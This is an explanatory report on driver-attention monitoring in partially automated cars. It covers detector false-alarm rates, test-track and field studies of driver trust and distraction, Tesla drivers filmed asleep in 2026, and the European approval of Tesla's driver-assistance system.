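Even a good detector gives many false alarms if most of the driving it monitors is attentive. Suppose a driver is inattentive in 5% of the 360 ten-second windows in an hour, or 18 windows. A detector that catches 90% of inattentive windows (its sensitivity) would correctly flag about 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of attentive windows (its false-positive rate), it would give about 17 false alarms in the other 342. The driver would get an alert about every two minutes, and about half of the alerts would be false.

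A more careful driver gets a higher proportion of false alerts. If the driver is inattentive in only 1% of the windows, the same detector gives about 3 correct alerts and 18 false ones. Limiting the first driver to one false alert an hour would require a false-positive rate of about 0.3%.

An engineer can reduce false alerts by requiring stronger evidence before an alert, but the detector will then miss more lapses. The table shows three invented settings for the driver who is inattentive 5% of the time.

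| Setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Lapses caught, of 18 | False alerts per hour | F₁ | F₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence needed | 70% | 1% | 13 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Original example | 90% | 5% | 16 | 17 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Weak evidence enough | 98% | 15% | 18 | 51 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

The last two columns combine both kinds of error into one score, *F*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and *R* is sensitivity. A larger β gives more weight to missed lapses. The strictest setting scores highest with β = 1, and the most sensitive one scores highest by a small margin with β = 5, so the best detector depends on how much worse a missed lapse is than a needless alert. DiMatteo and colleagues found that research on driver monitoring generally weights the two errors equally without justifying this.

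The case for fewer alerts is that people start to ignore or turn off a warning that is often wrong. European drivers can switch off the mandatory distraction warning for the rest of a trip, but it comes back on when they next start the car. *Your attention please*, a road test of monitors in six new cars, says that this reset makes the poorly executed monitors even more aggravating.

DiMatteo and colleagues reply that false alerts are tolerable if the alerts keep their effect when repeated. They suggest that a car could respond to inattention by handing back part of the driving, for example by announcing that it will switch off cruise control and waiting for the driver to confirm. A driver who has to control the speed has a reason to pay attention, even if the detector was wrong. They take the idea from aviation and acknowledge that it needs testing in cars. Seventeen needless handovers an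 hour would probably be worse than 17 needless chimes, since research has found that switching control every minute or less makes people work harder.

It seems easier to defend a more modest version, in which weak evidence can turn on a small light but braking requires strong evidence. A false light does little harm, and the European drowsiness rule already allows carmakers to show information before the warning. The car can also wait for a second suspicious ten-second window before it responds. If errors in successive windows were independent, this would cut false positives in the example from 5% to 0.25% and still catch 81% of lapses lasting 20 seconds or more. But errors caused by sunglasses or an unusual face tend to persist, and ten extra seconds is a long time to wait when the driver is reading a phone.

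For fleets, some companies use trained staff to check the video before notifying a manager, which may reduce false reports. Deans and colleagues interpret the European rules as preventing built-in systems from sending such data outside the car, so private owners probably could not use this service.

### Which limits better sensors could remove

Better engineering should reduce errors caused by poor light, covered faces, drivers the system has not seen before and phones outside the usual gaze zones. In these cases the monitor fails to record something physically visible, and more varied training data, more cameras and tests on unseen drivers address the problem. Drivers can also deceive cameras, and designers can make this harder but probably never impossible.

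Cameras are limited in their ability to detect alcohol, but breath-testing devices that prevent a car from starting already measure it reliably. These devices cost $70 to $200 to install and $60 to $100 a month to maintain, according to Deuber and colleagues. They also require the driver to give a breath sample, whereas American regulators want a passive system. The remaining problem is to measure alcohol cheaply without the driver's help.

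Sleepiness is harder to detect because there is no equivalent of a breath test for it. The Virginia Tech researchers found that combining measures can help, and cameras should become dependable at detecting drivers who are close to falling asleep. Milder sleepiness will probably remain hard to detect reliably, since even drivers often misjudge their own.

Mind-wandering is the strongest case for a lasting limit on driver monitoring. A sharper camera can measure blinks and pupils more precisely, but both also change for reasons unrelated to attention, and researchers can check a detector's results only against what drivers report. If a driver's mind wandered for half of a dull hour, even a perfect detector would flag 180 of the 360 windows, and no driver would put up with 180 alerts.

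## Whether looking at the road means being ready to act

A driver can also see a hazard, pay attention to it and still do nothing, because they expect the car to deal with it. A camera can't directly measure that expectation. If monitored drivers look straight at a hazard and still don't act in time, better gaze monitoring alone can't be enough.

### Half an hour of good automation

The best-known test of this is in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 106 Volvo employees, one at a time, at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the lead vehicle swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have seen the object several seconds earlier, as they came through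 a curve, before the lead vehicle hid it again.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. All of them looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds, in one case for 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody hit anything, but only six drivers steered away, only one of them before the braking began.

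The other two experiments removed the automatic braking and added safeguards. In the second, 16 drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limits. They got a reminder if they looked away continuously for more than 3.4 seconds, or for most of a 12-second period. In the third, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and shown what to do about it. Half of them also got a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

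The reminders worked as designed. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without them. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers with reminders, or 28%, hit the object.

| Instructions | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
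| Two-page manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

The differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the whole group's crash rate is about 19% to 39%, and even the lower end is substantial.

A later analysis of the same 76 people by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. But in the third experiment, 56% of the drivers who crashed glanced away at some point between five and ten seconds before the crash, compared with 18% of those who avoided the object. A stricter gaze monitor might therefore have helped some of those who crashed.

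### Why the drivers waited

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what drivers expected the car to do. In interviews, most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or realised too late that they needed to act. One had been about to steer but thought the car would go around the bag. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the conflict at 6.2 on average, while the other drivers rated it at 3.8.

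Drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just hit a balloon car may claim to have trusted the automation in order to explain why they did nothing. The timing of the drivers' movements is better evidence. Pipkorn and colleagues coded the videos for the first visible sign of surprise and the first steering movement. High-trust drivers showed surprise a median of 7.6 seconds before reaching the object, almost the same as the 7.3 seconds for low-trust drivers. But the low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before the object and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. All 21 crashes happened to high-trust drivers, and none to the 26 low-trust drivers.

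So the trusting drivers seem to have noticed the problem as early as the others and then waited longer. Pipkorn and colleagues interpret this using predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues apply to driving in *Great expectations*. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register and responds when the prediction fails. Looming, the growth of an object's image as the car approaches it, is an important signal in driving. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the looming to stop, and so tolerates more of it before acting.

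Pipkorn and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this account especially well. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared drivers whose adaptive cruise control had silently failed with drivers using conventional cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. When the vehicle ahead braked, the drivers with adaptive cruise control took longer to brake. Neither group had been controlling the speed by foot, so the most likely difference between them was what they expected the car to do.

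Expectation can't fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. High-trust drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Four of the five who crashed in the second experiment also said they had not noticed the bag when it first came into view, though their eyes were on the path ahead. That sounds more like a failure of attention. Both probably played a part, with trust making drivers wait and late noticing leaving some of them too little time to recover.

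The same experiments suggest that monitoring might identify drivers who are likely to crash. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten, Victor and colleagues used the behaviour of 54 of the drivers over the whole trip to develop an algorithm for predicting who would crash. Pipkorn and colleagues list three warning signs from that work. The most common was paying little visual attention to the road, which applied to 70% of the drivers who crashed, and another was responding slowly to reminders. A camera-based system could log both. The third was an unusually fixed gaze on the centre of the road, which would count as ideal behaviour under most alert rules. The algorithm would still have to work on drivers other than those used to develop it.

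### Hands on the wheel

Making drivers hold the wheel did not help in these experiments. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to. Drivers with their hands already on the wheel did not start steering sooner either. They began 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

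With 30 people in each group, though, the results are compatible with anything from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more, so they don't show that holding the wheel is useless. It may also matter more for other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel, and more of them then intervened successfully when the car silently drifted out of its lane. A driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex if the car suddenly steers the wrong way, but has to decide to act when there is an object straight ahead, because the wheel doesn't move unexpectedly.

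### An experiment in which alerts did help

The most favourable evidence for alerts comes from the University of Iowa's driving simulator. In *Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) divided 24 people into three groups of eight for a 40-minute motorway drive. The US Department of Transportation and Aisin, which supplied the monitoring camera, funded the study. Participants could play a trivia game on a tablet while the car drove, and the researchers offered them extra pay for answering 100 questions.

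One group had no monitoring, while a second got an alert after facing away from the road for about 30 seconds. At seemingly random moments, the researchers blanked the screens and asked drivers to mark where the surrounding vehicles had been. The group with alerts got 80% of the positions right, compared with 73% for the group without monitoring. Drivers who got alerts also faced the road 35% of the time, compared with 15% for the other group. When the automation suddenly failed in a curve, they put their hands on the wheel sooner and drifted less from the centre of the lane.

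For the third group, the car used the monitor only to adjust its takeover requests. Drivers who were facing away got a "Look Forward" message three seconds before the request, but they did not steer significantly sooner than drivers without monitoring. The planned takeovers, before roadworks, left little room for improvement, because even the unmonitored drivers had seven seconds' notice and nobody hit anything. In the sudden failures, steering was not clearly faster even though the message arrived three seconds before the failure, which a real car could manage only if it could predict the failure.

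The pattern suggests that keeping drivers aware of the traffic throughout the trip works better than a well-timed alert at the end, but the evidence is weak. The *p*-values for the benefits of regular alerts ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, and none would be significant after a strict correction for the six measures tested.

Gaspar and colleagues' result also conflicts less with the test-track crashes than it first appears to. They tested alerts against no monitoring at all, in people they had paid to look away. More importantly, their car sounded an alarm when the automation failed, whereas Victor's drivers got no alarm and had to work out for themselves that the car was not going to act. Regular alerts could well make drivers respond faster to an alarm without helping them realise that they need to act when no alarm sounds.

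According to Pipkorn and colleagues, who cite two reviews from 2019, the evidence on how drivers respond to critical situations after automated driving comes mainly from systems that prompt them to act. The average takeover time in these experiments measures how fast people respond to a request, but it doesn't include the time a Level 2 driver spends wondering whether the car will handle the situation. On the test track, that delay seems to have distinguished many of the drivers who crashed from those who did not.

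Newer gaze studies don't fill this gap. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator. They found that people concentrated on the road when driving by hand but looked at the car's display for long periods when the automation was driving. They also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which up to 40% of drivers' gaze went to the instruments after a takeover request. Drivers may therefore spend the first moments after a request reading about the problem instead of looking at it. But Cai and colleagues measured where people looked, not how well they took over, so we can infer little about readiness from their results.

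### How much one surprise can show

Each of Victor's drivers met the stationary object only once. This was necessary because a second balloon car would not have surprised anyone, but it means the experiments measure only first encounters. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) takes the opposite approach. In every automated drive in its simulator, the car headed for a collision with a motorcycle without alerting the driver, and the researchers told participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions. This yields much more data from each person, but people who have learned to expect a failure no longer resemble owners whose cars have worked well for months.

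The test conditions could have inflated the crash rate. The track had no other traffic, and a safety driver and a test leader sat in the back of the car. Some participants said that it was a controlled test and that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene, and on a real motorway, fear might have made them act. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would, and the researchers had told them that the study was about their experience of "autonomous driving". However, having to report their sleepiness every six minutes may have lowered the crash rate by keeping drivers more alert than they would be alone.

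The most serious gap is that nobody drove manually through the same conflict. With only three seconds to react, some manual drivers would presumably have hit the bag too. The low-trust drivers show that people could avoid the object in that time, but they are not a control group, because they may have been more careful drivers to begin with. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on silent failures in Level 2 cars, cites a study that partly fills this gap. Drivers in that study braked later and took over less well after such a failure than when driving manually. So automation probably added to the crashes, but it is impossible to say how many of the 21 it caused.

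Half an hour is also a short time to get used to a system. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, participants first made several city drives with a reliable system, which then failed at the end of the last one. Two participants, or 9%, hit an obstacle, and another 86% or so intervened only after the car had broken a speed limit. Eight of these late responders came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. The crash rate is lower than on Victor's track, but the situations differ too much for a direct comparison. Trust can also build up outside a laboratory. *Do you trust me?* reports that after a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car made an evasive manoeuvre around a suddenly revealed hazard, though this was harmless because the car was handling the hazard.

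### Can drivers learn not to wait?

Victor and colleagues used training to try to correct drivers' false beliefs about the car, but about as many trained drivers crashed (27%) as drivers who had only read the manual (31%). The trained drivers had heard that the car would not detect objects in the road. They then spent half an hour in a car that made no mistakes, which seems to have influenced them more than the training. One driver said they trusted the car because it had acted "error-free during the drive thus far".

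Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) manipulated expectations more directly in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA. They told 96 people that the car's steering was either more or less capable, regardless of how capable it really was. Participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched a video. Midway through the track session, the car either left its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that the car in front had blocked from view.

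People who had heard that the car was capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, but they responded to the surprise no more slowly than the others. Thirteen people had not responded after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. In the slow-vehicle event, several attentive drivers chose not to brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do", and the adaptive cruise control slowed the car. They behaved much like Victor's drivers, and the main difference is that this car could handle the situation.

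Training looks more promising when a failure has a recognisable cause. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, taught 16 people to identify predictable failures, and they took over sooner in those than in unpredictable ones. Similar training could probably teach an owner that the car loses track of faint lane markings. It's much harder to learn when the car will miss stopped cars if it usually detects them.

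Experiencing a failure might teach drivers a stronger lesson, but the evidence is mixed. After the surprise, Russell's drivers spent slightly less of their time looking away from the road (by 3.2 percentage points) and were more likely to hold the wheel, even though the researchers had told them to expect no more planned surprises. Their stated trust in the steering did not change significantly. *How Can I Trust You?*, a Level 3 simulator study by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), found that trust fell immediately after a failure and then fully recovered. Victor's second experiment also included an early failure, in which the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later. If a driver did nothing about the drift, the car eventually steered itself back into its lane, so some drivers may have learned that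 the car corrects its own mistakes.

Another option, proposed in *From Awareness to Intent*, is to display the hazards the car perceives and the path it plans to take. A driver who could see a stopped vehicle through the windscreen but not on the display would know that the car had missed it. This addresses the right problem, because it shows the driver when not to rely on the car. However, the driver has to look at the display and notice that something is missing, which may be too much to do with three seconds left.

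A monitor might also look for signs of readiness other than gaze. Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024), in *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*, set out a model for choosing readiness thresholds that a monitoring system could apply. Holding the wheel might be one sign of readiness. In Victor's second experiment, all 11 drivers who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who crashed touched it. But a car can treat idle hands as a problem only if it has detected a hazard, and then it could brake or sound a warning instead.

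The limit therefore comes partly from what drivers believe, but it is still hard to remove. A driver who expects the car to brake for an obstacle may be right 99 times in 100. Waiting for the car to brake is then a reasonable habit that is occasionally disastrous, and each successful stop strengthens it. Correcting the belief means persuading people to act as though the car will fail when, in their own experience, it almost never does.

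The wider dispute depends on the share of dangerous lapses in which the driver is looking ahead and waiting. Suppose a monitor catches all other dangerous lapses and every alert works. Monitored driving would still be worse than manual driving if these undetectable lapses made up more than 1/*k* of the total, where *k* is the factor by which automation multiplies dangerous lapses in the earlier formula. That threshold is half for *k* = 2 and 27% for *k* = 3.7. The 28% crash rate on the test track is the share of drivers who failed in a situation the researchers staged. It does not give the share of lapses, because nobody has measured how often such situations arise on the road.

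## How supervision changes with use and with better automation

Drivers in Victor's study had half an hour to get used to their car, whereas owners have months to learn how well the automation drives and how long they can ignore the road before an alert comes. Two field studies by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, published in September 2024, followed new users through their first month. The cars, a 2020 Tesla and a 2017 Volvo, monitored attention through steering torque alone, not gaze. The studies therefore describe an earlier generation of equipment, but they still show how people adapt to an alert rule.

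### A month with Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. After 90 minutes of training, each used a Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month.

Autopilot's first alert was silent. A message, an icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen told the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, a tone usually sounded, followed by more tones. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

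The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Only 72 of these went beyond the silent stage. The table shows the estimated alert rates for each week and the number of lockouts.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent alerts only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
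| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Drivers triggered more alerts as the month went on but got much better at stopping them before they escalated. The escalation rate fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks (95% confidence interval 23% to 83%).

The researchers also coded what drivers were doing during each alert and in the ten seconds before and after it. Around the silent alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share of time spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, rose by 9 points. Drivers still took just under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but after the alert stopped, they took it off again about a second sooner.

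Drivers' glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points, but their glances at the central screen fell by 8. They therefore probably spent about as much time looking at the road around the time of the alerts as they had at the start, and mainly changed where they looked when they looked away.

The torque sensor was also unreliable at detecting hands on the wheel. In 52% of the silent alerts that the researchers could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough to register. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% just before a silent alert to 56% during it, mostly because they looked at the screen that displayed the alert.

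Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, in two cases within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues see the falling number of lockouts as a sign that they deter misuse. That is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from one driver, and the first few lockouts evidently did not deter that driver.

The study does not show how attentive people were over a whole trip, because the researchers looked only at the periods around alerts. A driver who read a phone and nudged the wheel often enough to prevent any alert would not appear in the data. Sunglasses and darkness also left about a third of the silent alerts without usable glance data.

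### A month with Pilot Assist

The Volvo study does compare automation with manual driving. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, gave 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, the company's partial automation, for four weeks each. The dealer updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately:

- Group A (10 people) drove before either update.
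- Group B (10 people) drove after an update that kept the automatic steering on more continuously.
- Group C (9 people) drove after a second update, which made the alerts more insistent.

The table shows how much of their highway driving time people spent handling a phone, operating the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
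|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, people in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted from the beginning for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This is true of the second half of the month, but over the full four weeks only group C was clearly more distracted with the automation. Weighting each period by the hours driven gives distraction rates of about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% without it for group A, and about 11% and 12% for group B.

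The figures for the second half also come from very little driving. Group B's ten members used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours in those two weeks, so their 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on activities like eating and grooming. Group A used it for about an hour. Group C used it for nearly eight hours, but its difference from manual driving in that period was not statistically significant.

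Small amounts of behaviour can sound dramatic when reported as relative increases. According to a correction to IIHS's earlier report on group A, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist. In the later analysis, hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% in the first two weeks to 6.2% in the last two, which was less than four minutes in total.

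Group C's high level of distraction may have had little to do with the software. For this group, the researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways, and the training emphasised the benefits of the automation. Drivers in all three groups also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Some may have done so before a distracting activity, such as eating breakfast. The automation would then partly move distraction from manual to assisted driving instead of adding to it.

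Moving distraction this way could make it less dangerous. Reagan and colleagues say that eating or using a phone should be safer while the car steers and keeps its distance, other things being equal, but that nobody has demonstrated this. They think the safety of partial automation will depend on whether the car's support outweighs the extra distraction it encourages.

### Why both sides claim these results

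People who want better monitoring can read the Tesla study as evidence that alerts work but that the carmaker measured the wrong thing. Harkey said that if you train people to think attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do". The drivers learned to do whatever stopped the alert, and a few used a knee to nudge the wheel. If the alert had stopped only when they looked at the road, they would presumably have learned to do that. Mueller and colleagues also suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating them faster and taking account of how often a driver has triggered them recently.

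Critics can reply that the drivers learned to avoid alerts rather than to supervise the car. Train drivers did something similar with their vigilance devices, as did AAA's testers with cameras. A driver who knows that an alert comes after five unbroken seconds of looking away from the road could repeatedly look down for four seconds and up for one, and so spend 80% of the trip looking away without triggering an alert. A rule that adds up recent glances would catch this, but it could not show that the driver took in the traffic during a one-second look. IIHS itself notes that if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of engagement between them have little value.

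The field studies can't settle this, since neither car tracked gaze. In the earlier formula, *r* counts only the alerts that restore useful attention in time. The Tesla study measured how quickly drivers touched the wheel, which is much easier to achieve than restoring attention. Mueller made a similar distinction when she called the alerts "very effective" at changing behaviour but said better safeguards were needed to turn that change into attentive driving. The Tesla study does suggest that a strict gaze rule would at least shorten the lapses that drivers learn to get away with.

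### Drivers who sleep in a more capable car

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a better test of whether improved automation undoes the benefits of improved monitoring. It is still a Level 2 system, but it obeys traffic signals and drives on city streets, and it monitors the driver with the cabin camera, which Autopilot did not use for monitoring in 2020.

In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system is on, explaining, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." His explanation matches the critics' argument, but it is only one driver's account.

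Some owners defeat the camera. Popa mentions sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owner propped in front of the lens, and Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* mentions a folded banknote draped over it. Engineers can already build systems that detect a covered lens, as the Fords in the IIHS ratings showed.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, about the videos on 9 September 2026. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the cabin camera when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat, or when the lens is obstructed. He also asked how many crashes since January 2024 had involved inattentive or drowsy drivers using the automation, and what findings would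 lead the agency to call the monitoring a safety defect. He requested an answer by 30 September, but the department does not appear to have published one.

NHTSA is investigating about 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The investigation is about whether the system recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time, so it may not answer Krishnamoorthi's questions about sleep.

Tesla did not immediately comment on the letter, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The company has said that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and it also makes the driver responsible in its manual.

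Another of Tesla's messages fits that position badly. The letter cites a WIRED report that some cars had begun showing drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Krishnamoorthi objects that this encourages people to use a system that needs supervision just when they are less able to supervise it. Whether the message does harm depends on what the driver would otherwise do. If someone is determined to drive home tired, a car that steers may well be safer than one that doesn't, but the message could encourage a driver who would have stopped for a rest to keep driving. Tesla could serve both drivers better by telling them to stop, and by slowing the car if they showed signs of falling asleep.

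A month later, on 13 October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they had not independently confirmed that it was active. In November, police in Ottawa charged another Tesla driver with sleeping at the wheel (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*).

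### Why the videos give no rate

The videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep per hour of driving, because they give neither the total number of sleeping episodes nor the hours driven. The 43 videos would imply 4,300 episodes if one in a hundred ends up online, and 4.3 million if one in 100,000 does. Nobody knows which is closer. The 17 videos from 2026 could reflect more sleeping, more cars with the system, or more interest in filming sleeping Tesla drivers.

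Even the count of 43 is uncertain. ABC7 News could not confirm that a man in one such video was asleep, though his eyes were closed and his head was back. Carscoops describes another in which it was unclear whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot. Some drivers may also be pretending to sleep. The California citations are more reliable in that an officer stopped each driver, but their number depends on how many officers were looking.

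Videos will also overrepresent sleep during automated driving, even if people fall asleep equally often when driving by hand. Manual drivers who fall asleep often leave the road or wake up within seconds, before anyone can film them, while a car that keeps its lane gives a passing driver time to get out a phone.

The videos are still evidence against a strong claim for the monitor. Closed eyes are among the easiest signs for a camera to detect, so if even a few of these drivers slept for long, either they had fooled the system or it responded too slowly. A viewer can't tell from a clip of a few seconds whether the driver slept for long or an alert was about to wake them. Tesla's cabin data could give a better estimate, although drivers who cover the camera or wear sunglasses would be partly missing from that too.

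### Looser alerts in America, stricter ones in Europe

Tesla has been changing its driver alerts in opposite directions in the United States and Europe. At the start of 2023, Elon Musk agreed with a Twitter user that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on Tesla's system should be able to turn off the reminder to hold the wheel. The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA was looking into the exchange. Musk's reply treats experience as a reason for less monitoring. This view gets some support from the MIT researchers' explanation of their 2019 result, which was that drivers learn the automation's limits through use. The month-long studies suggest the opposite, though their drivers had far less than 10,000 miles of practice.

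UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays an Electrek article, reports that American drivers have been able to take their hands off the wheel at any speed since Tesla switched to camera monitoring in 2024, even though the company says hands should be on the wheel. It also says that Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would effectively allow texting with Full Self-Driving within a month or two. He later said that whether a driver could text depended on the road situation. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain his claim.

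A rule that allows more inattention when traffic is light makes some sense, since a lapse on an empty road is usually less dangerous. But the car would be deciding how closely the driver needs to watch from its own detection of traffic. If it has missed a stopped truck, it may relax the alerts just when the driver needs to notice the truck.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which also governs when such systems must alert the driver. Popa reports that the approval followed 18 months of work, 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checks against more than 400 requirements. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they stay attentive and responsible, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators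 on self-driving safety data* (2026).

Other countries can recognise the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so by September. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) counted nine countries by early November, adding Croatia, Czechia, Latvia and Slovakia, and UA.News later reported ten, including Finland. These adoptions show that governments trust RDW, but they add no evidence about drivers. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, said on 1 December that a vote was possible on 15 December.

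RDW has approved stricter monitoring for Europe, where the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Alerts will come earlier, and a driver who is distracted during a manoeuvre will receive a full violation. Drivers will have to hold the wheel when travelling above 130 km/h, where that is legal. RDW also mentioned measures against misuse but did not describe them, so outsiders can't judge whether they would stop someone from fooling the system with sunglasses or a photograph.

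Another change cuts how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a 130 km/h motorway, this lowers the maximum from a theoretical 195 km/h to 143 km/h, which helps whether or not the driver monitor works.

The original approval is difficult to assess because the file is confidential at Tesla's request. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU on the basis of one country's decision. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation of Tesla's evidence. The company compared cars driven by its own professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The engineers had driven too few miles to compare crash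 rates, so Tesla used signs such as hard braking and horn use. RDW denies that Tesla misled it and says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently.

The choice of drivers matters most here, because even an accurate comparison based on professionals could provide little evidence about owners after six months. The 1.6 million kilometres of testing can likewise provide a great deal of evidence about how the car drives, but much less about how closely people will watch it once they are used to it.

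### When better automation outweighs worse supervision

Suppose a car has a failure that needs human intervention once every 1,000 miles, and its driver misses 10% of these failures. Over 100,000 miles, 10 of the 100 failures go unhandled. An improved version fails once every 10,000 miles, but the driver now trusts it and misses 50%, so 5 of the 10 failures over the same distance go unhandled. The share of failures the driver misses is five times as high, yet unhandled failures halve, from one every 10,000 miles to one every 20,000.

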